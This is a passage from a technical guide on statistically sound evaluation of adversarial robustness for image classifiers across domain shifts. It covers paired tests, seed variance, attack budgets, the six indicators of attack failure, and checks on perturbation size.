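McNemar's test accounts only for chance in the choice of images. It assumes that the images are independent and that the attack is equally thorough on both networks. Patches from one tissue slide are not independent, and if PGD misses more adversarial examples on X than on Y, a low p-value may reflect the weakness of the attack. If two models are equally robust, a separate test at the 5% level on each of the 19 shifts in OODRobustBench would still produce about one false alarm. The evaluator should name the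 main comparison in advance or correct for the number of tests.

### Combining the paired test with several seeds

The 1.4% applies to two particular networks. A claim that method X is better than method Y also has to allow for training seeds. Suppose that the evaluator trains four pairs of networks, each pair with the same seed and data split, and attacks all eight on the same 1,000 images. The differences are 2.5, −0.5, 4.0 and 1.2 points, so the first pair is the one in the example above. Their mean is 1.8 and their standard deviation is 1.91. With three degrees of freedom, the interval is

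1.8 ± 3.18 × 1.91/√4 = 1.8 ± 3.0

or −1.2 to 4.8 points. The first pair alone seemed to favour X quite clearly, but the four pairs together are compatible with no difference between the methods.

This interval still leaves out part of the image sampling error, because all four pairs share the same images. To include it, the evaluator can average X's result minus Y's over the seeds for each image and take the standard deviation of these averages, s_image. With S seeds and n images, a cautious standard error is

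SE = √( s_seed²/S + s_image²/n )

It is conservative because both terms include variation specific to one combination of seed and image. If s_image is 22 points, the terms are 0.92 and 0.48, the standard error is 1.18, and the interval widens to about −2.0 to 5.6.

The two terms also show where extra effort would help most. Doubling the images to 2,000 would narrow the margin from ±3.8 points to ±3.4. Doubling the seeds to eight would narrow it to ±2.3, with the same amount of attack computation as doubling the images but twice the training. We would learn little about other domains from either change, because that requires a sample of domains, and PACS has only four.

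### Spending the attack budget

PGD is fast enough to use during development to check whether a change to the training method is promising. Evaluators should run it on source validation images, preferably with a margin loss, and shouldn't rely on its results alone in the final comparison.

Once the models are fixed, a fast, strong attack such as MM5 can cover every domain. AutoAttack then needs to run only on a random subset of each domain, which the evaluator chooses before seeing any results and keeps the same for all models and seeds. For the ResNet-18 that Gao and colleagues timed, running AutoAttack on 1,000 source images and 1,000 images from each of the 19 shifts in OODRobustBench would add 3.3 hours to the 4 hours that MM5 needs for the whole benchmark.

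The subset can correct the result on the full set. Suppose that accuracy under MM5 is 35.1% on 10,000 images. On the fixed 1,000, AutoAttack finds adversarial examples for four images that withstood MM5. Counting an image as robust only if it withstands both attacks, the estimate for the full set is

35.1 − 0.4 = 34.7%

The standard error is 0.2 points for the correction and about 0.5 for the MM5 figure, which gives a combined standard error of roughly 0.5. An estimate from the 1,000 AutoAttack results alone would have a standard error of 1.5. If AutoAttack finds no new adversarial examples on the subset, the true correction could still be as large as 0.3 points, the upper end of a 95% interval for zero events in 1,000.

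Defences that break RobustBench's rules or reject suspicious images also need an adaptive attack, even if they do well in these tests. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) documents such attacks on thirteen defences. For each defence, the researchers searched its paper and source code for reasons the original evaluation might have missed something, then built an attack to test them. They add that some of the techniques may still improve robustness, even where the original evaluation was inadequate.

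For a defence that can reject images, Carlini and colleagues ask for a curve showing how its clean accuracy changes with the rejection threshold. On a new domain, a detector tuned on source images may reject clean images because they contain fog or an unfamiliar stain. The evaluator should therefore fix the threshold on the source domain and report the share of clean images rejected in each target domain.

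### Six signs that an attack has failed

An attack can fail without an error message. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) gives six measurable signs of such failure and a remedy for each.

| Sign | How to detect it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Replace the faulty component's gradient (BPDA) |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more on average after tiny random changes | Average over random draws (EOT) |
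| Silent success | The search found an adversarial example but returned a later, harmless point | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a substitute model but not the real one | Attack the whole defence |
| Failure without a limit | The attack fails even when ε is unlimited | Change the loss |

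They check the first two on ten images before the main attack, because either would make a full run pointless. They check the next three after the attack, and the last on a few images if the attack still fails for no apparent reason.

Silent success is easy to overlook because it comes from the attack code, not the model. In 2021, Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD implementations of four widely used libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. PGD accuracy measured with such code can be too high even with good settings.

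The remedies sometimes changed the result completely. One defence, made up of several networks, had 48% accuracy under 10 steps of PGD and 0% under 100 steps. The accuracy of the defence by Xiao and colleagues that had triggered RobustBench's warning fell from 67% to 9%. APGD alone had left it at 28% or 35%, depending on the loss. These figures come from 100 images per model, so the 9% has a standard error of about 3 points and is compatible with the 7.40% that Croce and colleagues obtained by restarting Square Attack.

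The sixth sign, failure at an unlimited ε, is harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues found it in all six adversarially robust classifiers they checked with APGD, and they call those evaluations unreliable. One of the six came from Rebuffi and colleagues. But for two networks from that group on RobustBench, adding another strong attack to AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by only 0.02 and 0.06 points. The sign is a reason to try another loss, but it doesn't show that the result at 8/255 is far off.

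### Published guidance and shifted images

The checklist by Carlini and colleagues is still a good basis for a report on any single domain. One of its simplest checks is to double the number of iterations, which should not make the attack succeed more often. They warn against following the list mechanically, since a useless defence could pass every item. Pintor and colleagues note that thirteen defences published after the checklist still had faulty evaluations, and they developed their indicators partly because researchers found the checklist's advice hard to apply.

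Both documents deal with attacks on in-distribution images. Carlini and colleagues describe the attacker as making small changes to inputs from the data-generating distribution, for example the test set. They also recommend testing defences that claim general robustness on common corruptions such as blur, but without attacking the corrupted images. Their list doesn't cover how to choose a checkpoint for a new domain or how to weight domains in an average. Pintor and colleagues drew their 100 images from each model's own test set.

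The indicators may need checking again on every domain. In their tests, one classifier gave almost equal scores to all classes when an input lay far from its training data. This made the denominator of the DLR loss, a difference between scores, extremely small, and the attack stalled. APGD left 20% accuracy with the DLR loss and 2% with cross-entropy. Images from a new domain may lie far from the training data even before an attack, so an attack that passed all six checks on source images could fail in the same way on target images. Ten images per domain are enough for the checks that take the least compute.

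Later studies have refined individual parts of this guidance. Melis and colleagues (2025) measured which components of AutoAttack are worth the computation they require, and Scionis and colleagues (2026) replaced the single ε with a curve, but both studied CIFAR-10 or ImageNet models, not new domains. *You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* (2026) covers 13 datasets but is about test-time defences for CLIP.

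Croce and colleagues took the usual values of ε from earlier work, which chose them so that perturbations within the limit should not change the true label of any in-distribution image. An evaluator who uses 8/255 on sketches or tissue patches has to check that this still holds, by asking people who know the images to label a sample of attacked ones from each domain.
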